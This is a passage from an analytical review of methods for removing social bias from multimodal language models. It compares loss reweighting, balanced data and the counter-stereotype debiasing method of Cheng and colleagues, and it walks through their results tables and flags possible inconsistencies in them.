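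Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as Cheng and colleagues' do. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is training with the ordinary equally weighted loss.) Their simplest proof concerns a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, which limits the parameter values that training can reach. Only one set of reachable values fits all the labels, so if training fits them all, it must end with those values, whatever weights it used.

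The end point depends on where training started. Training doesn't change any component of the starting parameters that is orthogonal to all the training inputs. If fine-tuning an MLLM worked like this, some inherited bias could survive on images unlike those in the fine-tuning set, and no choice of loss weights would remove it. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks, but their proof relies on an approximation in which the network behaves almost like a linear model. We don't yet know how well that approximation describes an MLLM.

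All these results come from training that continues until the model's predictions settle, and fine-tuning rarely lasts that long. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize sentences with the same meaning, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under extreme loss weights. BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four epochs. Cheng and colleagues report about 18 GPU-hours per training session, which probably allows only a few passes over the CMSC training images. Loss weights could make a large difference that early in training.

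*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analysed this early stage. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With equal loss weights, the network had learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only around step 183. With loss weights based on frequency, it had made progress on all four digits by step 70.

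They explain the delay with a simplified network in which the common classes have *R* times as many examples as the rare ones. The time between learning the first and the last distinction, relative to the time needed for the first, is

$$\sqrt{R} - 1$$

under equal weights. Suitable weights keep it below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, however large *R* is. For *R* = 10, they reduce it from 2.16 to 0.13. For balanced data *R* is 1, and there is no delay to remove. But this network starts from small random parameters, with no prior preference. In the toy the data are balanced, so the whole delay comes from the biased start. The analysis therefore supports the general idea that weights can save time, without showing how much time they save on a model that is already biased.

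Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the effect of weights, as did batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers. The strength of the debiasing then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced both the early effect and the influence of L2 regularization. It also confirmed that weights failed to correct for an imbalance between image classes in a deep network.

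### Evidence from large models and from balanced subsets

Fine-tuning experiments on large models show that loss weights can matter over practical training lengths. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on the same data with several different loss weightings, keeping all other settings fixed. Accuracy on VCWorld, a biology benchmark, ranged from 0.528 to 0.696. The lowest score came from an existing method modified to put extra weight on difficult examples, so emphasizing them does not automatically improve accuracy. These weights mostly applied to single tokens, not to groups of people.

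*LaSeR* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, and weighting the classes made those judgements less biased towards the more common class. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools in its field and lists fairness between groups among its uses. Both uses involve groups or classes that are not equally common in the data.

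Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, compared weighting and balancing directly in a multimodal model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name species, using datasets in which some species were far more common than others. Besides the ordinary loss, they tried focal loss (which emphasizes difficult examples), weights based on class frequency, and balanced sampling, which shows the model every class equally often. These are the scores on the rarest species:

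| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Focal loss | Frequency weights | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel family (accuracy, %) | 42.9 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| Damselflies (accuracy, %) | 43.5 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| Birds (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Crop pests (F1, %) | 23.8 | 31.1 | 28.4 | 37.3 |

On three of the four datasets, balanced sampling helped much more than either change to the loss. On damselflies, it didn't help the rare species and lowered overall accuracy from 57.0% to 54.3%. Weighting the loss produced small gains on squirrels and damselflies, but each gain probably reflects a single test image, judging by the increments in which the scores change. The test concerns learning rare species, not unlearning a stereotype, but it provides no evidence that an ordinary loss keeps a model from benefiting from balanced data.

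Park and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours the correct ones. They gave extra weight to species that were both rare and often misidentified by the fine-tuned model. Like Cheng and colleagues' method, this weighting uses the model's measured failures. Accuracy on the rarest squirrels rose from 42.9% to 48.4%, compared with 42.1% for reinforcement learning without the extra weight. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 46.8%, when they updated the error rates after each epoch instead of measuring them once.

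Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison between balanced data and weights based on a model's errors, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They used four datasets in which a label correlates with an irrelevant attribute. In one, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can learn to predict hair colour from gender. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute it handled worst.

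The simplest remedy tested was to discard examples until all combinations were equally common, then train with the ordinary loss. The most sophisticated was group DRO, which keeps all the data and continually shifts weight towards the combinations with the highest loss. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% without correction, 78.4% with fixed weights that made the combinations count equally, 78.8% with the balanced subset and 80.5% with group DRO.

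Group DRO's lead came entirely from one text dataset, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% against 68.9% for the balanced subset. On the other three datasets, the balanced subset averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading clue in MultiNLI, words such as "never", affects only a small part of the data, so discarding examples to remove it does more harm than good. A dataset generated to be balanced, such as CMSC, avoids much of that harm.

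The balanced subset was also the least sensitive to the length of training. When the researchers chose only among models trained with weak regularization and without early stopping, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with the balanced subset, 10.3 with group DRO, and 12 with fixed weights. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples changes a network's predictions even when reweighting them does not.

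These experiments are still an easier test of balanced data than social debiasing is. Idrissi and colleagues started from pretrained networks but gave each one a new, randomly initialized final layer, so it had no existing tendency to label women blond. An MLLM that already answers "nurse" for women has to unlearn that tendency as well as learn a task, and a short training run may not be enough for an equally weighted loss to do both.

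## Weighting images against the bias: the method and its results

Counter-stereotype debiasing (CSD) is meant to make a short training run more effective by giving extra influence to images that the model neglects. Before each epoch it changes how often each image appears, and during the epoch it multiplies each image's loss by a weight. Both adjustments depend on the model's Skew, so LLaVA and Qwen-VL are trained differently on the same balanced dataset.

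### From Skew to copies and weights

The model first labels the images, which gives a Skew for every pairing of attribute and concept. Each image has one correct concept and shows a person with a race, a gender and an age, so three Skew values apply to it. Cheng and colleagues use the value furthest from zero. For an image of a young White woman whose correct label is "nurse", that value might be the Skew of women for "nurse".

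This rule can emphasize the wrong image. Suppose a model labels women as nurses too often (Skew 0.34) and Latino people as nurses too rarely (Skew −0.40). A picture of a Latina nurse is assigned −0.40, so CSD emphasizes it, even though it also reinforces the link between nurses and women. The rule will often choose negative values over positive ones, because Skew has an upper limit but no lower limit.

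The next step is resampling. If an image's Skew *s* is positive, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and *s* + τ₁ and keeps the image only if the number is larger than *s*. The probability of keeping it is therefore

$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{\tau_1}{s+\tau_1} = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

at the published threshold of τ₁ = 1. If *s* is zero or negative, the image always stays in. The algorithm also adds the size of *s* to a running total for that pairing of attribute and concept. When the total passes a second threshold, also 1, the current image goes in a second time and the total returns to zero. With a Skew of −0.51, this happens at every second image, so two pictures of male nurses become three. No image gets more than one extra copy, which means that resampling treats a Skew of −3 no differently from a Skew of −1.1.

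The last step changes the loss. Cheng and colleagues replace the plain average with what they call the Social Fairness Loss:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-s_i}\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

The weight is therefore the inverse of the ratio inside the logarithm that defines Skew:

$$e^{-s} = \frac{\gamma_{a|c}}{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}} = \frac{\text{true share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

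For the earlier model that gave 70% of its "nurse" labels to women, the weights are 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for female nurses and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for male nurses. These weights depend on how common a group is among the model's answers rather than on class frequency, so they still have an effect when the data are balanced.

Resampling and weighting multiply each other:

| Skew | Share of the label, relative to a fair share | Average copies per image | Loss weight | Copies × weight |
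|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 4.4 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.51 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| −1.62 | 0.2 | 2 | 5.0 | 10 |

CSD is a strong intervention, at least at the beginning. In the example, an image of a male nurse starts with nearly five times the emphasis of an image of a female nurse. The first and last rows use LLaVA-7B's MaxSkew and MinSkew on the CMSC test images before fine-tuning. If the model's Skew on the training images is similar, the most neglected images for a typical concept start with about 110 times the emphasis of the most favoured ones.

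The weights are also least reliable where they are largest. A very negative Skew means that few images of a group received the label, and if one image received it instead of two, the weight doubles. If no images received it, the weight is infinite, unless the method includes a correction that the paper doesn't describe.

### Why the weights have to change during training

The two-logit toy model from the previous section, which starts at 3 for female nurses and 1 for male nurses, shows how the weights act over time. A fixed weight *w* multiplies the rate at which a logit rises:

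$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{w}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad z + e^{z} = wt + \text{constant}$$

The toy model's Skew is zero, so the weights of 0.71 and 1.67 from the example above stand in for those a biased model would produce.

| Training time | Gap with equal weights | Gap with fixed weights of 0.71 and 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.18 | −0.61 |

After 20 units of training, the weights have closed the gap, while equal weighting still leaves about a third of it. Adding the resampling closes it after about 10 units. A small part of the weights' advantage comes from their averaging 1.19 instead of 1, which slightly increases training overall. If they were scaled down to average 1, the gap after 2 units would be 1.46, still smaller than the 1.64 under equal weighting.

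If the weights stay fixed, the gap then reverses and eventually settles at ln(0.71/1.67), or −0.85. This hardly matters for clear pictures of nurses, because by time 100 the model assigns the right answer a probability of about 99% for both genders. Byrd and Lipton saw the influence of weights fade in a similar way.

It matters more for pictures that give no clue to the occupation. Take ambiguous photographs of men, half of them with the correct answer "nurse" and half with "doctor", and a model that starts by calling 30% of the men and 70% of the women nurses. For the men, the weights are 1.67 on "nurse" and 0.71 on "doctor". Apart from a constant factor, the average loss for a predicted probability *p* of "nurse" is

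$$-1.67\,\ln p - 0.71\,\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 1.67/(1.67 + 0.71) = 0.70. For women the same calculation gives 0.30. Training to the end with fixed weights would therefore produce the exact mirror image of the original bias. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* reports a lasting tilt of this kind. When no straight boundary could separate the training data, a linear model still gave more test examples the heavily weighted label at the end of training.

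Equal weights would end at a fair 0.50 for both genders, but more slowly, because at the start the CSD weights push the men's probability up about 2.4 times as hard. If CSD keeps remeasuring Skew as the model changes, its weights start out strong, shrink as the predicted shares approach the true ones, and return to 1 when the shares match. In this toy example, this ideal version of CSD reaches the same end point sooner than direct fine-tuning.

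Cheng and colleagues resample before every epoch and describe the loss weights as adjusting dynamically during fine-tuning. But they don't state how many epochs they trained for or how often they remeasured Skew for the loss. If they trained for only one epoch, the resampling would reflect only the untuned model. Fine-tuning for fairness can run longer. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (2026) scores models with the same log ratio, and its fine-tuning baseline runs for five epochs.

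### What direct fine-tuning achieves and what CSD adds

For the ICCV paper, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, Qwen-VL and Bunny on CMSC's training images, using either the ordinary loss (direct fine-tuning) or CSD. They then measured Skew on the synthetic workers in SocialCounterfactuals, the real faces in FairFace, and the CMSC test images. Each cell below gives the score before fine-tuning, after direct fine-tuning and after CSD.

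| Test | Model | MinSkew | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMSC | LLaVA-7B | −1.62, −0.71, −0.49 | 1.48, 0.81, 0.56 |
| CMSC | LLaVA-13B | −1.67, −1.51, −0.82 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.42 |
| CMSC | Qwen-VL | −1.51, −0.82, −0.62 | 1.10, 1.02, 0.72 |
| CMSC | Bunny | −1.58, −0.82, −0.77 | 1.42, 0.90, 0.16 |
| FairFace | LLaVA-7B | −2.88, −1.02, −0.86 | 0.65, 0.49, 0.40 |
| FairFace | LLaVA-13B | −3.36, −1.31, −0.71 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.38 |
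| FairFace | Qwen-VL | −1.63, −1.39, −0.77 | 0.85, 0.69, 0.26 |
| FairFace | Bunny | −1.14, −1.00, −0.90 | 0.53, 0.42, 0.26 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | LLaVA-7B | −2.06, −0.47, −0.35 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.31 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | LLaVA-13B | −2.57, −0.47, −0.31 | 0.38, 0.41, 0.37 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | Qwen-VL | −0.61, −0.28, −0.24 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.29 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | Bunny | −0.43, −0.42, −0.40 | 0.61, 0.59, 0.55 |

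CSD beats direct fine-tuning on all 24 scores when both use the same models and images. This comparison tests the weak form of the claim, and the result favours weighting.

Direct fine-tuning still produces much of the improvement. On LLaVA-7B's FairFace MinSkew, it accounts for 92% of the total improvement between the untuned model and CSD. Direct fine-tuning brought the worst-off group for a typical occupation to 36% of its fair share, and CSD brought it to 42%. Direct fine-tuning achieves more than half of the total improvement on 14 of the table's 24 scores. These results contradict the strong form of the claim that treating all images equally is ineffective.

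Direct fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement on nine of the twelve MinSkew scores but on only five of the twelve MaxSkew scores. CSD therefore tends to contribute relatively more to reducing favouritism towards the most favoured group, which is perhaps surprising because it was designed around neglected groups. Qwen-VL on FairFace is the clearest case. Its most favoured group for a typical occupation received 2.3 times its fair share before training, 2.0 times after direct fine-tuning and 1.3 times after CSD.

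CSD achieved its best MinSkew result on LLaVA-13B. Direct fine-tuning barely changed the model's score on CMSC, but CSD brought it to −0.82. Cheng and colleagues also plotted this model's Skew for individual pairings. Direct fine-tuning lowered the average but left some pairings with extreme values, while CSD removed the noticeable extremes. A weight that grows with the size of the bias should have this effect.

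With CSD, Bunny's MaxSkew on CMSC drops from 0.90 to 0.16, the largest gain over direct fine-tuning in the table, but its MinSkew improves by only 0.05. When one gender loses share, the other gains the same amount, so a low MaxSkew with a poor MinSkew is possible mainly if single races are underrepresented and their lost share is spread thinly over the other six. On SocialCounterfactuals, neither CSD nor direct fine-tuning improves Bunny's results much.

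Cheng and colleagues included one other baseline, a training-free adaptation of POPE, which comes from research on models that report objects that aren't in the image. It made MinSkew on CMSC worse in all four models but beat CSD on one score, Bunny's MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals (−0.34 against −0.40). It is not a close competitor, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare CSD with other ways of weighting images. A comparison with focal loss, for example, which needs no race or gender labels, would show whether CSD's demographic labels improve results beyond what weighting by the model's own errors achieves.

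### Side effects and the two components

None of this damaged the models' general abilities much. Across VQAv2, MMBench and TextVQA, the largest drop with CSD was about half a point, for Qwen-VL on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. Direct fine-tuning lost up to 0.8 points. Some scores rose, and the largest gain was Qwen-VL's on MMBench, from 74.1 to 75.6 with CSD. The extra emphasis on neglected images therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance on these benchmarks.

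In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, Cheng and colleagues trained the models with only the resampling or only the weighted loss. These are the MinSkew scores on the CMSC test images:

| Model | Direct fine-tuning | Resampling only | Weighted loss only | Both (CSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −0.71 | −0.70 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| LLaVA-13B | −1.51 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −0.82 |
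| Qwen-VL | −0.82 | −0.74 | −0.64 | −0.62 |
| Bunny | −0.82 | −0.81 | −0.79 | −0.77 |

Across the three tests and two measures, the weighted loss alone did better than resampling alone on 13 of 24 scores and worse on 11, so neither is clearly the main source of the improvement. That makes sense if the two methods do the same thing, since showing an image twice has roughly the same effect on a short training run as doubling its loss. For LLaVA-7B, nearly all the improvement comes from the loss, probably because its weights can reach 5 or more while resampling uses at most two copies of an image. For LLaVA-13B on FairFace, resampling works better.

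In the supplement to the ICCV paper, Cheng and colleagues also report the effect of direct fine-tuning on individual components of LLaVA-7B. MaxSkew on CMSC fell from 1.48 to 0.98 when they trained only the language component, to 1.00 when they trained only the visual one, and to 0.81 when they trained the whole model. Training either component alone thus achieved more than 70% of the full improvement. This suggests that training can correct the answers without changing the component where the bias originated, because the language model can learn to compensate for a biased visual encoder, and the encoder for a biased language model.

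They also tried LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It reached 0.99, which they compare with CSD's 0.56, but they don't say whether the LoRA run used CSD's weights. If it used the ordinary loss, it should be compared with full direct fine-tuning, which scored 0.81, and the difference is much smaller.

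### Results that point the other way

The supplement includes a second version of the main experiment, with SocialCounterfactuals as the training data in place of CMSC. These were the main results of the 2024 preprint. Combined with the ICCV results, they allow a comparison of two datasets and two training methods, here by MinSkew on FairFace:

| Model | Untuned | SocialCounterfactuals, direct | SocialCounterfactuals, CSD | CMSC, direct | CMSC, CSD |
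|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.78 | −0.86 | −1.02 | −0.86 |
| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −1.79 | −0.85 | −1.31 | −0.71 |
| Qwen-VL | −1.63 | −1.82 | −0.92 | −1.39 | −0.77 |
| Bunny | −1.14 | −1.10 | −1.07 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

For Qwen-VL, direct fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals made the bias on real faces worse. The worst-off group for a typical occupation went from about 20% of its fair share to 16%. The same training improved the model's MinSkew on SocialCounterfactuals' own images, from −0.61 to −0.34, but the improvement didn't extend to photographs. CSD, trained on the same dataset, raised the group to 40% of its fair share. This is the best single piece of evidence for the strong form of the claim, and the table as a whole supports weighting more than the CMSC results alone do. In three of the four models, CSD with the narrower dataset beats direct fine-tuning with the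 broader one.

Weighting doesn't rescue every dataset, though. Cheng and colleagues also trained the models on one of CMSC's three concept groups at a time. The cells give MinSkew on FairFace with direct fine-tuning and then with CSD:

| Model | Untuned | Personality only | Responsibility only | Education only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | −2.88 | −1.19, −1.17 | −1.98, −1.10 | −1.42, −0.99 |
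| LLaVA-13B | −3.36 | −3.32, −2.62 | −1.39, −1.35 | −3.43, −3.29 |
| Qwen-VL | −1.63 | −3.16, −3.10 | −3.47, −3.01 | −1.68, −1.35 |
| Bunny | −1.14 | −1.13, −1.13 | −1.13, −1.12 | −1.22, −1.09 |

Training Qwen-VL on the personality or the responsibility images lowered its MinSkew below −3, with or without CSD. The worst-off group fell from about 20% of its fair share to between 3% and 5%. CSD reduced the damage slightly but could not easily have prevented it, because it measures Skew only on the training concepts and has no information about occupations outside them.

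These numbers show no clear pattern. The responsibility images, which are the closest to occupations because they include chefs and tool users, gave LLaVA-13B nearly all the benefit of direct fine-tuning on CMSC but harmed Qwen-VL the most. One possible explanation is that MinSkew is sensitive to small counts. If Qwen-VL came to choose some occupations very rarely, a few more or fewer labels for one race would change its score a lot. Its MaxSkew on FairFace improved in the same runs, from 0.85 to about 0.7, which would fit a problem confined to a few rare labels. The supplement doesn't include the counts needed to confirm this. *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* averages the size of Skew over all pairs of group and concept, so its result depends less on extremes.

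Fine-tuning on one subset also lowers measured bias on another. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-VL's MaxSkew on the responsibility concepts was 2.27. After direct fine-tuning on the personality images alone, it was 0.35, although those images showed no tool users or chefs. Training on the responsibility images themselves brought it to 0.12. The starting value is above the maximum possible for a balanced test set, so the exact amounts are doubtful. But a large drop without any relevant images suggests that much of the change is general. The model may have learned to treat groups alike, or only to ignore the test question's opening words about race, gender and age.

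In these subset experiments, CSD scored better than direct fine-tuning in 118 of 120 comparisons. One of the two exceptions is large. When LLaVA-7B was trained on the personality images, its MaxSkew on the personality test was 1.67 with direct fine-tuning and 2.00 with CSD. Weighting therefore led to more favouritism than direct fine-tuning on the concepts the model had trained on. The other exception is a difference of 0.01 for LLaVA-13B on FairFace.

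### How reliable the numbers are

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports repeated training runs or error bars. Fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds gives somewhat different results, and these tables don't show how much they vary. The larger gains, such as LLaVA-13B's 0.69 on CMSC MinSkew, are probably too big to be due to chance, but Bunny's 0.02 on SocialCounterfactuals MinSkew could easily be.

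The consistency of the results is somewhat reassuring, since noise alone wouldn't favour CSD on all 24 scores. The ablation results are almost too consistent. On all 24 scores, each component alone beats direct fine-tuning, and both together beat either one. Five of the full method's wins over its better component are by less than 0.01, and the smallest is 0.5532 against 0.5534. If chance decided those five, they would all favour the full method at most one time in 32. The variation between runs may have been tiny, and a few repetitions would have shown whether it was.

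The tables also show signs of mistakes. LLaVA-7B's MinSkew on FairFace after CSD is −0.8622 both in the main paper, where the training data were CMSC, and in the supplement, where they were SocialCounterfactuals. Two models trained on different images would almost never agree to four decimal places, so one entry is probably a copy of the other. The value fits the neighbouring scores in both tables, so it isn't possible to tell which entry is right. If the CMSC entry is the copy, no measurement supports the gain from 36% to 42% of a fair share.

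Qwen-VL's scores on the general benchmarks have the same problem. All six, three after direct fine-tuning and three after CSD, are identical for the two training datasets, including the 75.59 on MMBench. These scores matter less to the argument, but because they are identical, at least one claim about preserved abilities lacks its own evidence.

The text and the tables disagree in places too. In their discussion of the ablation, Cheng and colleagues give a CMSC MinSkew of −0.6193 for Qwen-VL with resampling alone, but the table lists that figure for the full method and −0.7414 for resampling. The introduction reports a 30% bias reduction for LLaVA-7B on SocialCounterfactuals, but the calculation on FairFace MinSkew that yields 64% for CMSC yields 38% for SocialCounterfactuals. Both errors make the new work look better, though neither changes the ranking.

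The image prompts listed for CMSC also differ considerably between the 2024 preprint and the ICCV supplement, yet the untuned models' scores on CMSC are the same in both. New images would have changed the scores, so the test images presumably stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o vary the wording of the prompts during generation, so the two lists may be different variants. If they aren't, one list doesn't describe the images the models were tested on.

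The supplement also mentions a small user study, in which 85% of the votes went to the CSD model's answers over the original LLaVA's. This is encouraging, and it is the only evidence in either document on whether the new labels fit the pictures better. But Cheng and colleagues don't say how many people voted or how the pictures were chosen, and the voters didn't see answers from a directly fine-tuned model, which might have done just as well.

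The most serious weakness in the comparison may be the choice of learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A higher rate by itself lowers Skew but also reduces general ability, so a fair test would choose the best rate separately for each method. The supplement gives only one rate for LLaVA and one for Bunny. For Bunny, it reports a score of −1.0670 at the chosen rate, which is the score of the CSD model trained on SocialCounterfactuals; direct fine-tuning scored −1.1027. It therefore looks as if Cheng and colleagues picked the rate based on CSD's results and also used it for direct fine-tuning, which could account for some of CSD's advantage.

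## Whether fine-tuning can overwrite inherited bias

Balanced fine-tuning may leave bias behind because it barely changes the model, which is a simpler explanation than equal weights. Developers usually fine-tune with a low learning rate and a short run so that the model keeps its other abilities. If this is why the bias remains, stronger training on the same balanced images should remove it without any weighting.

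### The learning-rate test

The supplement to the 2024 preprint includes a partial test of this. Cheng and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B and Bunny at a range of learning rates and measured both MinSkew on FairFace and accuracy on TextVQA. In both models, higher rates moved MinSkew steadily closer to zero but sharply reduced TextVQA accuracy. These are the figures for Bunny:

| Learning rate | MinSkew on FairFace | Worst-off group's labels, relative to a fair share | TextVQA accuracy |
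|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −1.14 | 32% | 65.3% |
| 10⁻⁷ (the rate they chose) | −1.07 | 34% | 65.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.86 | 42% | 41.1% |

Raising the learning rate fiftyfold made the improvement over the untuned model about four times as large, so the learning rate limits how much bias the training removes. But Bunny lost more than a third of its accuracy on TextVQA, and the worst-off group for a typical occupation still received only 42% of its fair share. Some of the improvement may not be debiasing, since a model that ignores the image can also score close to zero.

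Changing the data reduced bias almost as much and lowered benchmark scores far less. When Cheng and colleagues trained Bunny with CSD on CMSC instead of SocialCounterfactuals, apparently at the same low rate, its MinSkew reached −0.90 and no benchmark fell by more than about half a point.

Too little training is consistent with only some of the differences between the models. The preprint lists learning rates of 10⁻⁷ for Bunny, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for LLaVA and 10⁻⁶ for Qwen-VL. Bunny had the lowest rate, and its FairFace MinSkew changed the least after direct fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals, although it was also less biased to begin with. But the same training made Qwen-VL's bias on real faces worse, which too little training can't explain, and Qwen-VL had the highest rate.

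### Equal cost to general ability

A fair comparison of direct fine-tuning and CSD should hold the loss of general ability constant. At the published rates, the loss was about the same. These are averages over VQAv2, MMBench and TextVQA for models trained on SocialCounterfactuals:

| Model | Untuned | Direct fine-tuning | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 67.1 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA-13B | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
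| Qwen-VL | 71.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| Bunny | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.6 |

CSD therefore didn't achieve its better Skew by damaging the model more. But neither method lowered benchmark scores much at these rates, so direct fine-tuning might also have worked at a higher rate before its scores fell. The published test doesn't show whether it could, because it appears to cover only CSD. A better test would raise each method's rate until it lost, say, one point on the benchmarks, and then compare the Skews.

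CSD may also take larger steps than direct fine-tuning at the same nominal rate. Considering one attribute at a time, the average loss weight over all images of a concept *c* is

$$\sum_a \gamma_{a|c}\cdot\frac{\gamma_{a|c}}{\hat{\gamma}_{a|c}} \;\ge\; 1$$

The average weight equals 1 only when the model's shares match the true ones. If a model gives women 90% of its "nurse" labels when half the nurses are men, the average weight is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.8. With plain gradient descent, this has much the same effect as nearly tripling the learning rate. Adam, a common optimizer for large models, rescales its steps and would cancel most of this effect. The preprint's description of the training doesn't name the optimizer.

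### Bias that survives a balanced target dataset

Research on image classifiers had asked the same question before MLLMs were common. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, trained small networks on a biased source dataset, adapted them to a target dataset without the bias, and checked whether the bias was still there. Their experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, comes closest to social bias. The task was to tell young faces from old ones, using these numbers of images:

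| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Unbiased source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In the biased source dataset, being male predicts being old, while in all three target datasets gender is unrelated to age. After 20 epochs of training on any of the targets, including the fully balanced one, networks first trained on the biased source still relied on gender more than those first trained on the unbiased source. Salman and colleagues present the remaining gaps only in charts, so it is clearer that the bias persisted than how much of it did.

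They also planted an artificial bias, which allowed tighter control. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled image dataset, and trained a network on the altered data. After adapting the network to other datasets, they measured how often adding the square to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The square still caused errors on a range of these datasets, though fewer when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only its last layer.

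They then debiased the target dataset by adding yellow squares at random to images of every class. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer. The amount of bias that transferred did not clearly depend on how often the square appeared in the source dataset.

Salman and colleagues explain the persistence with a linear model, much like the one Zhai and colleagues used, in which training on the target images doesn't change a bias about something absent from them. In an experiment that fits this model well, Salman and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which people often appeared with dogs but never with cats, then adapted it using 485 photographs of each animal with no people in them. The network remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, even when they retrained every layer.

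A balanced dataset avoids this problem only for the labels it includes. A dataset of occupations, for example, doesn't directly correct a link between a group and a personality trait. The CelebA result suggests that even including the relevant labels isn't always enough.

### Changing the correlation in the fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but they found that modest changes to the fine-tuning data corrected much of it. The 2024 preprint cites their paper for its direct fine-tuning baseline.

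They describe the data by its correlation level:

$$\frac{N(\text{women with the attribute})}{N(\text{women with the attribute}) + N(\text{men with the attribute})}$$

A correlation level of 20% for "eyebags" means one in five people with eyebags is a woman. In a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, 50% means no correlation. Wang and Russakovsky measured bias as the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men. A gap of −0.46 means the model wrongly detects eyebags much more often in men.

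Researchers tested when inherited bias matters by pretraining one network to recognize gender and three others to recognize hats, fringes or chubbiness. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images for eleven other attributes. For seven attributes, the gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three. It was more biased than all three for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

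A network is more likely to keep using gender when gender is strongly correlated with the target attribute in the fine-tuning data, or when the attribute has low salience, meaning that it is harder to learn than gender. Wang and Russakovsky measured salience by training a network on images in which two attributes always occurred together and then testing which of the two it had learned. Both effects were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because there were only 22 observations.

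The third factor is the number of images. For earrings, the gender-trained network became as fair as the comparison network after about 512 images, while eyebags, which are less salient, took about 4,096. CMSC has roughly 2,700 training images per concept. Thresholds from a small classifier don't carry over to an MLLM. But concepts such as "compassionate" are probably harder to see than a person's gender, so the salience result suggests that bias on them would be slow to remove. More images don't always help. In a test on everyday photographs with objects strongly correlated with gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the gender-trained network and the comparison network.

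To correct the bias, they varied the correlation level of the fine-tuning data, either by choosing different images or by reweighting the ones they had, and kept the test data at 20%. The results below are for eyebags, using MoCo, a network pretrained on unlabeled images. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks faces with eyebags above faces without them (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Correlation level | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
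|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% with different images removed about two fifths of the gap without lowering AUC. Moving to 40% removed nearly all of the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting also helped, but less, likely because it relies on the few women with eyebags already in the dataset, whereas new images add more.

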